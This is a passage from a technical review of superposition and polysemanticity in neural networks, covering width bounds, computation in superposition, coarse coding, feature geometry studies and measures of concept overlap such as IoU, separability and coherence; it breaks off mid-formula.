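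The factor of k² comes from keeping the error below ε for every combination of k active features. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features add less than ε to any readout. Random directions have overlaps below μ once the width is of order (log n)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives a width of order k² log n for fixed ε. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that in a narrower layer some readout must pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so an input with those k features active pushes the error above ε.

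The layer can be narrower if the readout searches for the smallest set of strengths that would produce the observed activity. A width of order k log(n/k) is then enough, but this search is far more complex than the operation a neuron performs. Garg and colleagues also prove that giving each linear readout a bias and an activation function, as in the toy model, does not help much in the worst case.

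Typical inputs are much easier to handle than the worst ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a given set of k active features and random directions, a width of order k log n is enough with high probability. For a million features with 100 active, cross-talk below 0.5 and an allowed failure chance of 1%, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 15,300. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination of active features, gives about 2.6 million, more than the one million neurons needed to give each feature its own. The proofs show that these widths are sufficient, but smaller layers might also work.

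*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds a similar gap for the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when the task is only to identify which features are active. A layer of d neurons can handle on the order of d/log n active features on typical inputs, but only about √d on the worst ones. One of the paper's examples stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. The theorem guarantees success for any three active features. With four, either an absent or a present feature can have a value of 4/7. Yet for one input with six active features, a cutoff of 6/7 perfectly separates present features from absent ones.

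### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored. For example, recognising the word "bank" in a text about rivers means combining two features with a logical AND. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing m such combinations, with inputs and outputs both in superposition, takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, whereas storing m features can take as few as order log m. The paper also constructs a network that computes them with order √m · log m neurons, which is close to the minimum. Therefore, d neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, but can compute at most about d²/log d.

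Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them because the weights must specify which inputs feed which outputs, while random directions are good enough for storage. Specifying just the order of m outputs takes about m log m bits. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d² must be at least of order m log m. For a million new features, the order alone takes about 18 million bits, which would fill the weights of a layer of about 4,300 neurons at one bit per weight.

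The lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in the family, given the right weights. Shi and colleagues point out that a network for one fixed task can be smaller, and describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it switches on only if at least two of them are active. The readout for each pair averages all neurons that receive both inputs. Other active inputs can also switch these neurons on, but if few inputs are active, this happens rarely enough to average out.

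It is less clear how readily training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were rare, the network shared its neurons among many more features. In a network with only a little sharing, some neurons had input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature gets its own value back, but one adds four times its strength to the other's output and receives only a quarter of the other's strength. Another neuron suppresses the output that would otherwise be too high.

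Shi and colleagues recount a later experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network got a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had mixed the features slightly into each other's targets, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also removed the mixing and found that a network trained on squared error still handled only half of the features. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which makes large errors count much more, the features shared neurons. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, although the outputs were about a fifth too small. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on how training penalises errors as well as on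 the number of neurons.

### From toy models to language models

In the toy model, rare features and a shortage of dimensions are enough to produce polysemantic neurons. This does not establish that they are the cause in a language model. The researchers choose the toy model's features, how often each one occurs and how much it matters, and the network only has to reproduce them. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its neurons. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of a shortage, because they can also form in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

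Elhage and colleagues rely instead on similarities between the toy model and real networks. Both contain monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more specific and presumably rarer things. Many neurons in the toy model respond strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, and researchers have seen the same pattern in language models. We would expect these similarities if the view were right, but they could have other explanations. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. When researchers at Redwood Research repeated some of the experiments, they found that the conditions under which features share a dimension depended considerably on the activation function.

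One attempt to test this view numerically compares networks of different widths. If a layer of width d stores many features in nearly random directions, their mean squared overlap is about 1/d, so errors from cross-talk should halve when the width doubles. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on openly available language models and found that loss fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, close to the predicted 1/d. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word) as one feature and measured overlap only in the final step, where the model turns its activity into a prediction.

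## The view that overlap records relations between concepts

If concepts overlap only because there are too few neurons, the best concepts to share a neuron are those that rarely occur together. In the toy model, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions when there was room. Other researchers expect nearly the opposite: related concepts should share neurons, because a network that learns something about one then partly learns it about the other. On this view, some cross-talk is useful, and a network with one neuron per concept would lose that benefit.

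### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues use the example of physical position to show how shared units can be more efficient than dedicated ones. Suppose 100 units, each on or off, must record where a dot lies in a square. A local scheme divides the square into 100 cells with one unit each, so it can distinguish only ten positions along a side. Coarse coding gives each unit a larger zone and lets the zones overlap. The dot switches on every unit whose zone contains it, and the combination of active units shows where it is.

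As the dot moves, this combination changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Suppose the zones are circles with random centres and a radius of one fifth of the square's side. A dot that crosses the square then passes through about 40 zones and crosses about 80 edges, so the code distinguishes about 80 positions instead of ten. For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions,

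accuracy is proportional to n · r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The combination of active units becomes more specific even though each unit becomes less so.

Coarse coding fails when several dots are close together, because many arrangements then activate the same units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest zones about as wide as the distance between dots that are present at the same time. Two nearby dots also activate mostly the same units, so they have similar effects on the next layer. This is useful only if the two dots should produce similar outputs.

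The same condition applies to concepts. A shared unit should stand for items that have other things in common. A unit active for every ape meets this condition, but one active for chimpanzees and teapots does not.

### How learning about one concept carries over to another

When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its output for gorillas can rise too, because the two species share a unit. Suppose one unit is active for all apes, each species also has its own unit, and all these units connect to a "likes onions" unit with weights of 0. Suppose also that learning fits the facts with the smallest possible sum of squared weight changes. To give chimpanzees a reading of 1, the ape unit and the chimpanzee unit each get a weight of 0.5. Gorillas also activate the ape unit, so their reading rises from 0 to 0.5, although the network was given no facts about gorillas.

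If the network also learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions (a reading of 0), the weight of the ape unit falls to 0.25 and the chimpanzee unit makes up the difference. The reading for gorillas is then 0.25. If gibbons and orangutans like onions too, the reading for gorillas is 0.75. Hinton and colleagues describe the same pattern in people, who would lower their estimate for gorillas after hearing that the other apes dislike onions but might still keep it above its starting point.

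The patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share one of their two active units, so 0.5 carries over from chimpanzees to gorillas. This carry-over is the cross-talk between the two concepts. Hinton and colleagues call it generalization when it helps and interference when the task is to remember unrelated items. If the patterns were perpendicular, the value for gorillas would stay at 0 in every case. A local scheme needs an extra mechanism to generalize, such as activity that spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the gorilla unit. With such a mechanism, each concept activates many units, so the scheme is hard to distinguish from a distributed one.

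Sharing neurons can also help items that have nothing in common. Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections of their 20-word network, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained it on all but a few of the words. Accuracy on the omitted words also improved substantially, even though words had been paired with meanings at random. Every weight helped to store every word, so retraining on some words removed noise that had also harmed the others. A benefit from shared neurons therefore does not by itself show that the overlap records a relation.

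Language models do generalize based on similarity. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) examined whether four models extend a property of a category to its members. The models' judgments depended strongly on how similar the nouns were, and similarity explained many of their mistakes. The study also found that the parts of the models' activity that produced these judgments reflected both category membership and similarity. These results are what one would expect from the 1986 argument, but the study did not test whether the models would generalize worse without the overlap.

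### When overlap adds to the correct reading

The toy model's features were mostly independent, unlike words in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the toy experiment with word statistics from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of the words occur in a block. As in the toy model, the network has to compress this list and rebuild it. The features are again known in advance, but they now have realistic correlations.

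Two words that always occur together show how overlap can help. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" share a single dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. Each word contributes 0.5 to its own reading and, through cross-talk, 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are correctly 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent.

More generally, a linear readout (with each feature measured from its average) satisfies

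cross-talk in the reading of i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − errorᵢ

where fᵢ is the true strength of feature i, ‖wᵢ‖² is the squared length of its direction, and errorᵢ is the true strength minus the reading. This follows from the definitions alone. The important case is when the features are so strongly correlated that their values vary along no more independent directions than the layer has dimensions. The best linear network then makes no error, and the cross-talk supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, this solution has an average squared length of 0.1, so on average only a tenth of a correct reading comes from the word itself.

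Real text only approximates this case. "December" often occurs without "Christmas", and the cross-talk then points to a word that is absent. Prieto and colleagues find that a network can combine both methods. It arranges words so that much of the cross-talk agrees with the signal, and uses the ReLU and a negative bias to remove much of the rest.

### Narrow layers and weight decay

Narrow layers and weight decay both favour this arrangement. A narrow layer has too few dimensions to represent the words without overlap. Weight decay, commonly used in training, penalises the sum of squared weights. Filtering out cross-talk takes a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the sum is about equal to the number of features. If features support each other's readings, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, it could fall from about 10,000 to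 1,000.

Prieto and colleagues first showed the effect of a network's width with 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, with correlated features next to each other. With six to ten dimensions, it instead placed them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the original toy model. With 12, every feature got its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

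The networks trained on Wikipedia changed in a similar way. With 200 dimensions, words formed distinct clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. "December" added to the reading of "Christmas", but if a text mentioned every month, their contributions nearly cancelled out. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in which months were present.

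The clearest evidence that overlap helped comes from comparing a word alone with the same word in its usual context. If cross-talk were only noise, the network should read a word best when it appears alone. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network explained almost none of the variance when each word appeared alone, but more than half in real texts. In 81% of the texts that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the network's reading of it.

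Even so, filtering remained the more common method. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half of the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each method dominates. Their networks also only rebuild lists of words, a much simpler task than writing text.

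In the earlier experiment, features that occur together got perpendicular directions, which seems to contradict these results. But the differences between those features also mattered a great deal there, and merging the features would have made them indistinguishable. Shi and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement depends on the data and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

### What a circle of months shows

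Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months mathematically. They observe that how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Because of this, a word embedding model, which gives each word a direction based on the words that occur near it, has to place the months along sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves forms a circle with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. On a perfect circle, January overlaps with February by 0.87, with April by 0 and with July by −1, so the overlap records distance in the calendar.

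The researchers found matching shapes in large language models. The months still formed a circle when they removed every sentence containing two month names, provided the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, which was enough to keep the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

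A circle can also form when no concepts occur together more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and no two inputs were correlated. A circle formed because the network calculated the answer using sines and cosines. They found something similar in a network that learned the compass directions between 1,000 American cities. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the map coordinates in its representation of each city, and to 22% when they removed the coordinates instead. The network calculates with these coordinates, so their layout is not evidence that separate concepts share dimensions. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a layout matches the concepts that actually occur together.

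### Overlap from a shared word form

Some neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts may respond to a word they share. If a neuron is active for both "bank" as a lender and "bank" as the side of a river, standard measures count two concepts, but the neuron may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 words that have clearly distinct meanings. They compared neuron activity in pairs of sentences of four kinds:

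| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) in both | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

If neurons mainly encoded meaning, synonyms should have more similar activity than two meanings of the same word. The opposite was true in all nine language models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a share of the full range:

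(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive value means word form contributes more to overlap than meaning does. In GPT-2 the value fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as the model used context to identify which meaning applied.

It is unclear how much polysemanticity this explains. For neurons that a standard measure counted as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. This is not a general rate, because it covers only inputs that contain words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for neurons that detect word forms, they reclassified about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that it had counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because they corrected for only the 50 strongest such neurons per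 word. Word forms cannot explain the neuron for cats and cars in an image classifier, which does not take words as input.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Of the features active for the test words, 18% to 36% did not distinguish between a word's meanings, and making the dictionary four times as large made almost no difference in GPT-2. Some of these features may not encode word forms either. One responded about equally to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on almost half of all inputs, so it is a poor detector of any particular word.

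### Incidental and structural overlap

Overlap can follow a pattern even between concepts with no apparent relation. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of sparse autoencoder features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions, measuring overlap by the cosine of the angle between the directions. Pairs that interfered in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, also did so in much larger models from the Llama and Gemma families. If each model assigned directions at random, we would not expect the same pairs to recur.

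This is good evidence that at least some overlap is not random, but it doesn't show that the overlap is useful. When the researchers looked for less obvious relations between the concepts, they could explain only a minority of the shared pairs. The models learned from broadly similar kinds of text, so they could have acquired the same accidental associations. In the larger models, the researchers tested whether one concept affected the other but did not measure the angle between their directions.

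*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural overlap. Overlap is incidental if a network stores two independent concepts in the same dimensions to save space. Marine biology and abstract algebra could share dimensions because they rarely appear in the same text. Overlap is structural if the arrangement of concepts represents how they relate, such as the order of the days of the week. Someone interpreting the network would want to undo incidental overlap but keep the information in structural overlap.

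One example of this view places five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Any two of rock, paper and scissors have an overlap of −0.5, heads and tails have an overlap of −1, and concepts from different groups have an overlap of 0. A method that returns five separate directions leaves out these groupings.

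To recover the groups, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix F = WWᵀ, which stays the same however one orders the features. In the example, F stretches every direction in the plane by 1.5 and every direction along the line by 2, which separates the two games. The method works fully if the features use all of the layer's capacity. They measure the share of a dimension that each feature uses by

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the sum runs over all features j, including i

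Rock, paper and scissors each use two thirds of a dimension, and heads and tails each use half. These fractions add up to 3, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total reaches the number of dimensions, each feature belongs to exactly one group, and groups with different stretching factors do not interfere. In 3,200 toy networks the total came very close to this limit, but the team has not confirmed this in language models.

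The method finds groups but does not show whether they are structural or incidental. The toy networks also form triangles and opposite pairs, even though their features are independent and so have no relations to record. How often concepts occur together does not show which groups are structural either. Heads and tails never occur together on a single toss, and marine biology and abstract algebra rarely occur together, but only the first pair is structural. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" that is zero for any two features that never occur together, whatever the angle between them, so this measure would not separate these cases.

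### The cost of learning related concepts together

Relatedness can also make learning harder. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, gave real concepts invented names so that language models could not rely on what they already knew. They then trained the models on facts about these concepts, such as what a thing can do or where it is found. Each target concept was trained alongside other concepts that were closely, moderately or weakly related to it. The table gives the average probability the models assigned to the correct answers about the target after training.

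| Model | Closely related | Moderately related | Weakly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 75.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |

Every model did worst with closely related concepts. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the table gives results for groups of only the 20 most, middle or least related concepts, because results for groups of 100 differed by less than two points. Its learning curves were furthest apart midway through training and then moved closer, so related concepts mainly slowed its learning.

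Closely related concepts also tend to have the same words in their answers, which could have lowered the models' results. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on GPT-2 Large with 100 target concepts, in which no target shared answer words with the other concepts and the types of facts were matched. Targets learned alongside closely related concepts still ended 11.6 percentage points lower than those learned alongside weakly related ones. Removing the shared answer words lowered the result by 2.2 points, so they had helped slightly.

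The calculation with apes suggests one reason. Each fact in the study has a single correct answer, and similar concepts often have different ones. So what the network carries over from one concept to a similar one is often wrong, and training has to correct it, as when the network learned that gibbons dislike onions. Yao and colleagues found that related concepts shared more of the model's connections, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

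In another experiment, models learned different types of facts one after the other, and learning related facts first helped. When GPT-2 Large learned which categories things belong to before it learned synonyms and opposites, its average score for the correct synonyms and opposites was 64% higher than after the same amount of training on unrelated biographies.

### Telling useful overlap from tolerated noise

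Prieto and colleagues' comparison for "Beatles" is a good starting point for testing whether overlap is noise or useful. If it is noise, other active concepts should on average make a reading worse, and if it is useful, the usual context should make the reading better. A stricter test would also shuffle the context, so that each word occurs as often as before but without the words that usually accompany it. Useful overlap should then lose its advantage. Running this test on a language model would first require a reliable list of the features and of the inputs on which each is present.

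Passing the test would not show whether a network with more room would need the overlap. In the experiment with 12 features, the circle helped the network make good use of scarce dimensions, but once every feature had its own dimension, the network rebuilt its inputs almost perfectly without the circle. Hinton and colleagues claim that overlap also helps a network judge cases it has not learned, and this benefit should remain even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

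Testing this claim would take two networks with more than enough dimensions for their concepts to be perpendicular, one of them trained with a penalty that keeps them so. Both would learn that chimpanzees like onions and then answer questions about gorillas. If the network with perpendicular concepts did worse on such questions across many kinds of facts, the overlap in the other network would be useful. If it did equally well, the overlap would be unnecessary. The test would also need to include facts on which similar concepts differ, because applying what is true of one concept to the other would then be a mistake.

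## How overlap between concepts is measured, and where the measures disagree

Researchers have measured overlap by counting the neurons that concepts share, comparing how strongly a neuron responds to each concept, calculating the angles between feature directions, and recording how often features are active together. These measures can rank the same concepts in opposite orders because each leaves out information that another uses.

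### Shared neurons

The simplest measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of items in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. It can compare the inputs that activate a neuron with the inputs that contain a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only for the dogs and the cat.

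| Concept | Share of activating pictures that contain the concept | Share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" scores as high as "pet" in one column, and "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet" in another, but only "pet" has an IoU of 1. Any count of shared neurons also depends on which concepts are tested. A researcher who tests for dogs and cats but not for pets will conclude that two concepts share this neuron.

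Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores of how well a concept fits a neuron. Starting from a correct concept, they checked whether the score fell when they removed half of the concept's labels at random, and whether it fell when they doubled the number of labels by adding random wrong ones. Only five scores reliably passed both tests, including IoU, F1 and correlation. Most of the others failed on rare concepts. If a concept is present on 1% of inputs and a neuron matches it perfectly, doubling the labels halves the IoU but lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

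Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most, as they are in the scores by Bills and colleagues. IoU requires a threshold for how much activity counts as active, and no single threshold suits every neuron. On neurons whose concept was known, correlation was better than IoU at ranking correct pairings above incorrect ones (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

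IoU can also measure how much the neurons for different concepts overlap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each concept, the researchers listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activity, then divided the number of neurons on every list by the number on at least one. The result for four parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) was about 38%. It was about 18% for the features of a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 of them, and lower still for one with about 65,000.

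With four lists of 80 neurons, an IoU of 38% means that between 36 and 57 neurons are on all four, depending on how many of the remaining neurons are on two or three. The concepts therefore have more than 38% of each list in common.

The IoU also depends on the number of concepts. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, the IoU for neurons was only about 9%. A neuron counts as shared only if it is on all 14 lists, so one that is on 13 lowers the IoU. The lower figure on DBpedia is therefore not evidence that Gemma separates kinds of entry better than parts of speech.

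Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the count with a different selection rule, in which a cutoff p determines how many neurons go on each list.

| Concepts | Units | IoU at p = 0.6 | IoU at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Neurons | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| Parts of speech | SAE, 16,000 features | 19.4% | 26.2% |
| Parts of speech | SAE, 65,000 features | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| DBpedia | Neurons | 11.6% | 21.0% |
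| DBpedia | SAE, 16,000 features | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| DBpedia | SAE, 65,000 features | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The order of the three is the same at every cutoff, so the finding that SAE features overlap less than neurons is fairly robust. The size of the difference varies with the set of concepts. Neurons overlap about twice as much as the smaller autoencoder's features for parts of speech, and 11 to 15 times as much for DBpedia.

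Two problems remain at any cutoff. First, a neuron that is very active on all text will be on every concept's list, although its activity is not evidence for any one concept over the others. Second, the neurons in this study are coordinates of the hidden state that one layer passes to the next. The choice of axes for that state is arbitrary, and rotating them would generally change the IoU.

### How strongly a neuron responds to each concept

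Suppose a neuron's activity is near 1 for texts about business and near 5 for texts about sport. If both averages are high enough to put the neuron on both topics' lists, it counts as shared, even though its activity distinguishes the topics almost perfectly. Conversely, a neuron that averages 5.0 for sport and 4.9 for science counts as dedicated to sport if the cutoff falls between these values, although its activity hardly distinguishes the two.

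Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. For one neuron and k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of the neuron's activity on inputs with concept i, and let m be the average of the k distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the separability score are

JSD = H(m) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the neuron responds to all concepts in the same way, since m then equals every fᵢ, and 1 if no two distributions overlap. When all concepts are equally common, the JSD is also the mutual information between the neuron's activity and the concept. If the business and sport neuron's activity is normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1, its separability is above 0.95.

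The score for a layer is the mean over its neurons. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Units | Parts of speech (4) | News topics (4) | Emotions (6) | DBpedia (14) | Named entities (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features, about 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 16,000 features, about 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
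| SAE, 65,000 features, about 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65,000 features, about 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |

Every autoencoder scored higher than the neurons on every dataset. The same was true in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the DBpedia score rose from 0.436 to 0.718. Among autoencoders of the same size, those with fewer active features scored higher. Fereidouni and colleagues also conclude that larger dictionaries separate concepts better, but the evidence is less clear because their larger autoencoders also had fewer active features. The large autoencoder with 197 active features beat the small one with 116 on only two of the five datasets.

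A neuron that responds to several concepts can have higher separability than one that responds to a single concept. With four parts of speech, a neuron that is strongly active for nouns and equally weak for the other three shows only whether a word is a noun. That provides 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four concepts, so the neuron scores 0.64. A neuron that is strongly active for both nouns and verbs, and weak for the other two, provides 1 bit and scores 0.71. With 14 concepts, a perfect detector for one of them scores only 0.31, below the average of 0.405 for Gemma's neurons on DBpedia.

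The one exception is that Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any neuron whose activity comes entirely from one concept, even if it is inactive on most texts with that concept. SAE features can meet this condition because they are exactly 0 on most inputs, but ordinary neurons in Gemma cannot because they are active on every input. The rule may therefore account for part of the difference between neurons and SAE features.

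### The probability of a concept given an activation

A layer's average cannot show what a particular activation is evidence for. The most literal measure of this is the posterior probability of a concept given the activation. If all k concepts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(concept i | activity x) = fᵢ(x) / Σ f_c(x), where the sum runs over all k concepts c

For the business and sport neuron, an activity of 2 makes business 98% likely. At 3 the two topics are equally likely, at 3.5 sport is 88% likely, and at 5 sport is almost certain. Low activity is evidence for business and high activity for sport, which no single label for the neuron could express. The posterior also quantifies ambiguity. If a text about sport produces an activity of 3.5, the probability of business is still 12%, even though business is absent. Fereidouni and colleagues compute these posteriors to suppress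 each activation in proportion to its link with an unwanted concept.

Assuming that concepts are equally common can greatly change the posterior. Suppose an activation is ten times as likely on texts about sport as on other texts. If half of all texts are about sport, the posterior is 91%, but if only 1% are, it is 9%. The ratio of ten is the same in both cases, so it better measures the evidence from the neuron itself.

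The posteriors also add up to 1, because each text or word in these datasets has exactly one label, so more evidence for sport means less evidence for business. Real texts can be about both, and in the four-neuron layer the worst errors occurred when several concepts were present at once. Neither the posterior nor the separability score, as defined here, covers such cases.

### Angles between directions

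Scores based on neurons also depend on how a layer's axes are oriented. For the two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, the IoU is 1, although readouts along their directions have no cross-talk. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which equals their dot product when both have length 1. It correctly stays at 0 here, because rotating the whole layer does not change it.

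To describe a whole dictionary, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the mean self-coherence of its n directions:

μ(D) = Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)² / (n(n − 1)), where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features

This is the mean squared overlap that the Welch bound limits, and it is 0.2 for the six concepts on four neurons. Squaring stops positive and negative overlaps from cancelling out, but it also removes the sign that would show which of the two a dictionary contains.

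Miller and colleagues connect μ(D) to interventions. Suppose linear readouts along the feature directions recover the strengths of all the features. Raising the strength of feature j by δ then changes the reading of every other feature i by δ(dᵢ · dⱼ). The squares of these side effects add up to δ²(n − 1)μ(D), averaged over j. In the four-neuron layer where activity adds up, raising cat by 1 raises the readings of car, sport, boat and snow by 0.5 each. The squares add up to 1, which matches (n − 1)μ(D) = 5 × 0.2.

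Their theorem extends this to the model's output. It compares the output after the change with the output of an ideal model that reads every feature without cross-talk:

average squared difference ≤ ½‖A‖² (E‖(DᵀD − I)z‖² + δ²(n − 1)μ(D))

Here z is the list of feature strengths, E is the average over inputs, and A is the matrix that turns strengths into scores for each possible output. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any list of strengths. The term with z is the cross-talk present before the intervention, and the term with δ is what the intervention adds. If the active features are chosen at random and their strengths are independent with mean zero, both terms are proportional to μ(D).

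Under the assumptions of a linear model, coherence sets an upper limit on side effects. Low coherence therefore guarantees that side effects are small, but high coherence does not show that they are large. A function such as the ReLU may filter them out, or the output may depend very little on the features involved.

An average over pairs can also miss extreme cases. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, so two nearly identical features raise μ(D) by less than one billionth. Mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two features, would reveal them, but it scores the entire dictionary by a single pair.

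### Feature capacity

The share of a dimension that a feature uses is also called its capacity, Cᵢ. Ivanov and colleagues calculated this share for rock, paper and scissors. Capacity is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all others, falls towards 0 as overlap grows, and is 0 for features that the network does not represent.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, interpret capacity as a squared correlation. A readout along the feature's direction wᵢ gives Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ, where xⱼ is the strength of feature j and the sum includes i. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the readout has a variance of Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² and its covariance with the true strength xᵢ is wᵢ · wᵢ. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives the squared correlation, (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², which is Cᵢ. Capacity is therefore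 the share of the readout's variance that comes from the feature itself, and the rest is cross-talk. In the four-neuron layer, each concept has an overlap of 0.5 with four others, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5. The six capacities add up to 3, which is less than the four available dimensions.

In one small model, capacity completely determines the cost of cross-talk. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected error can be written as

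(κ − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ nᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

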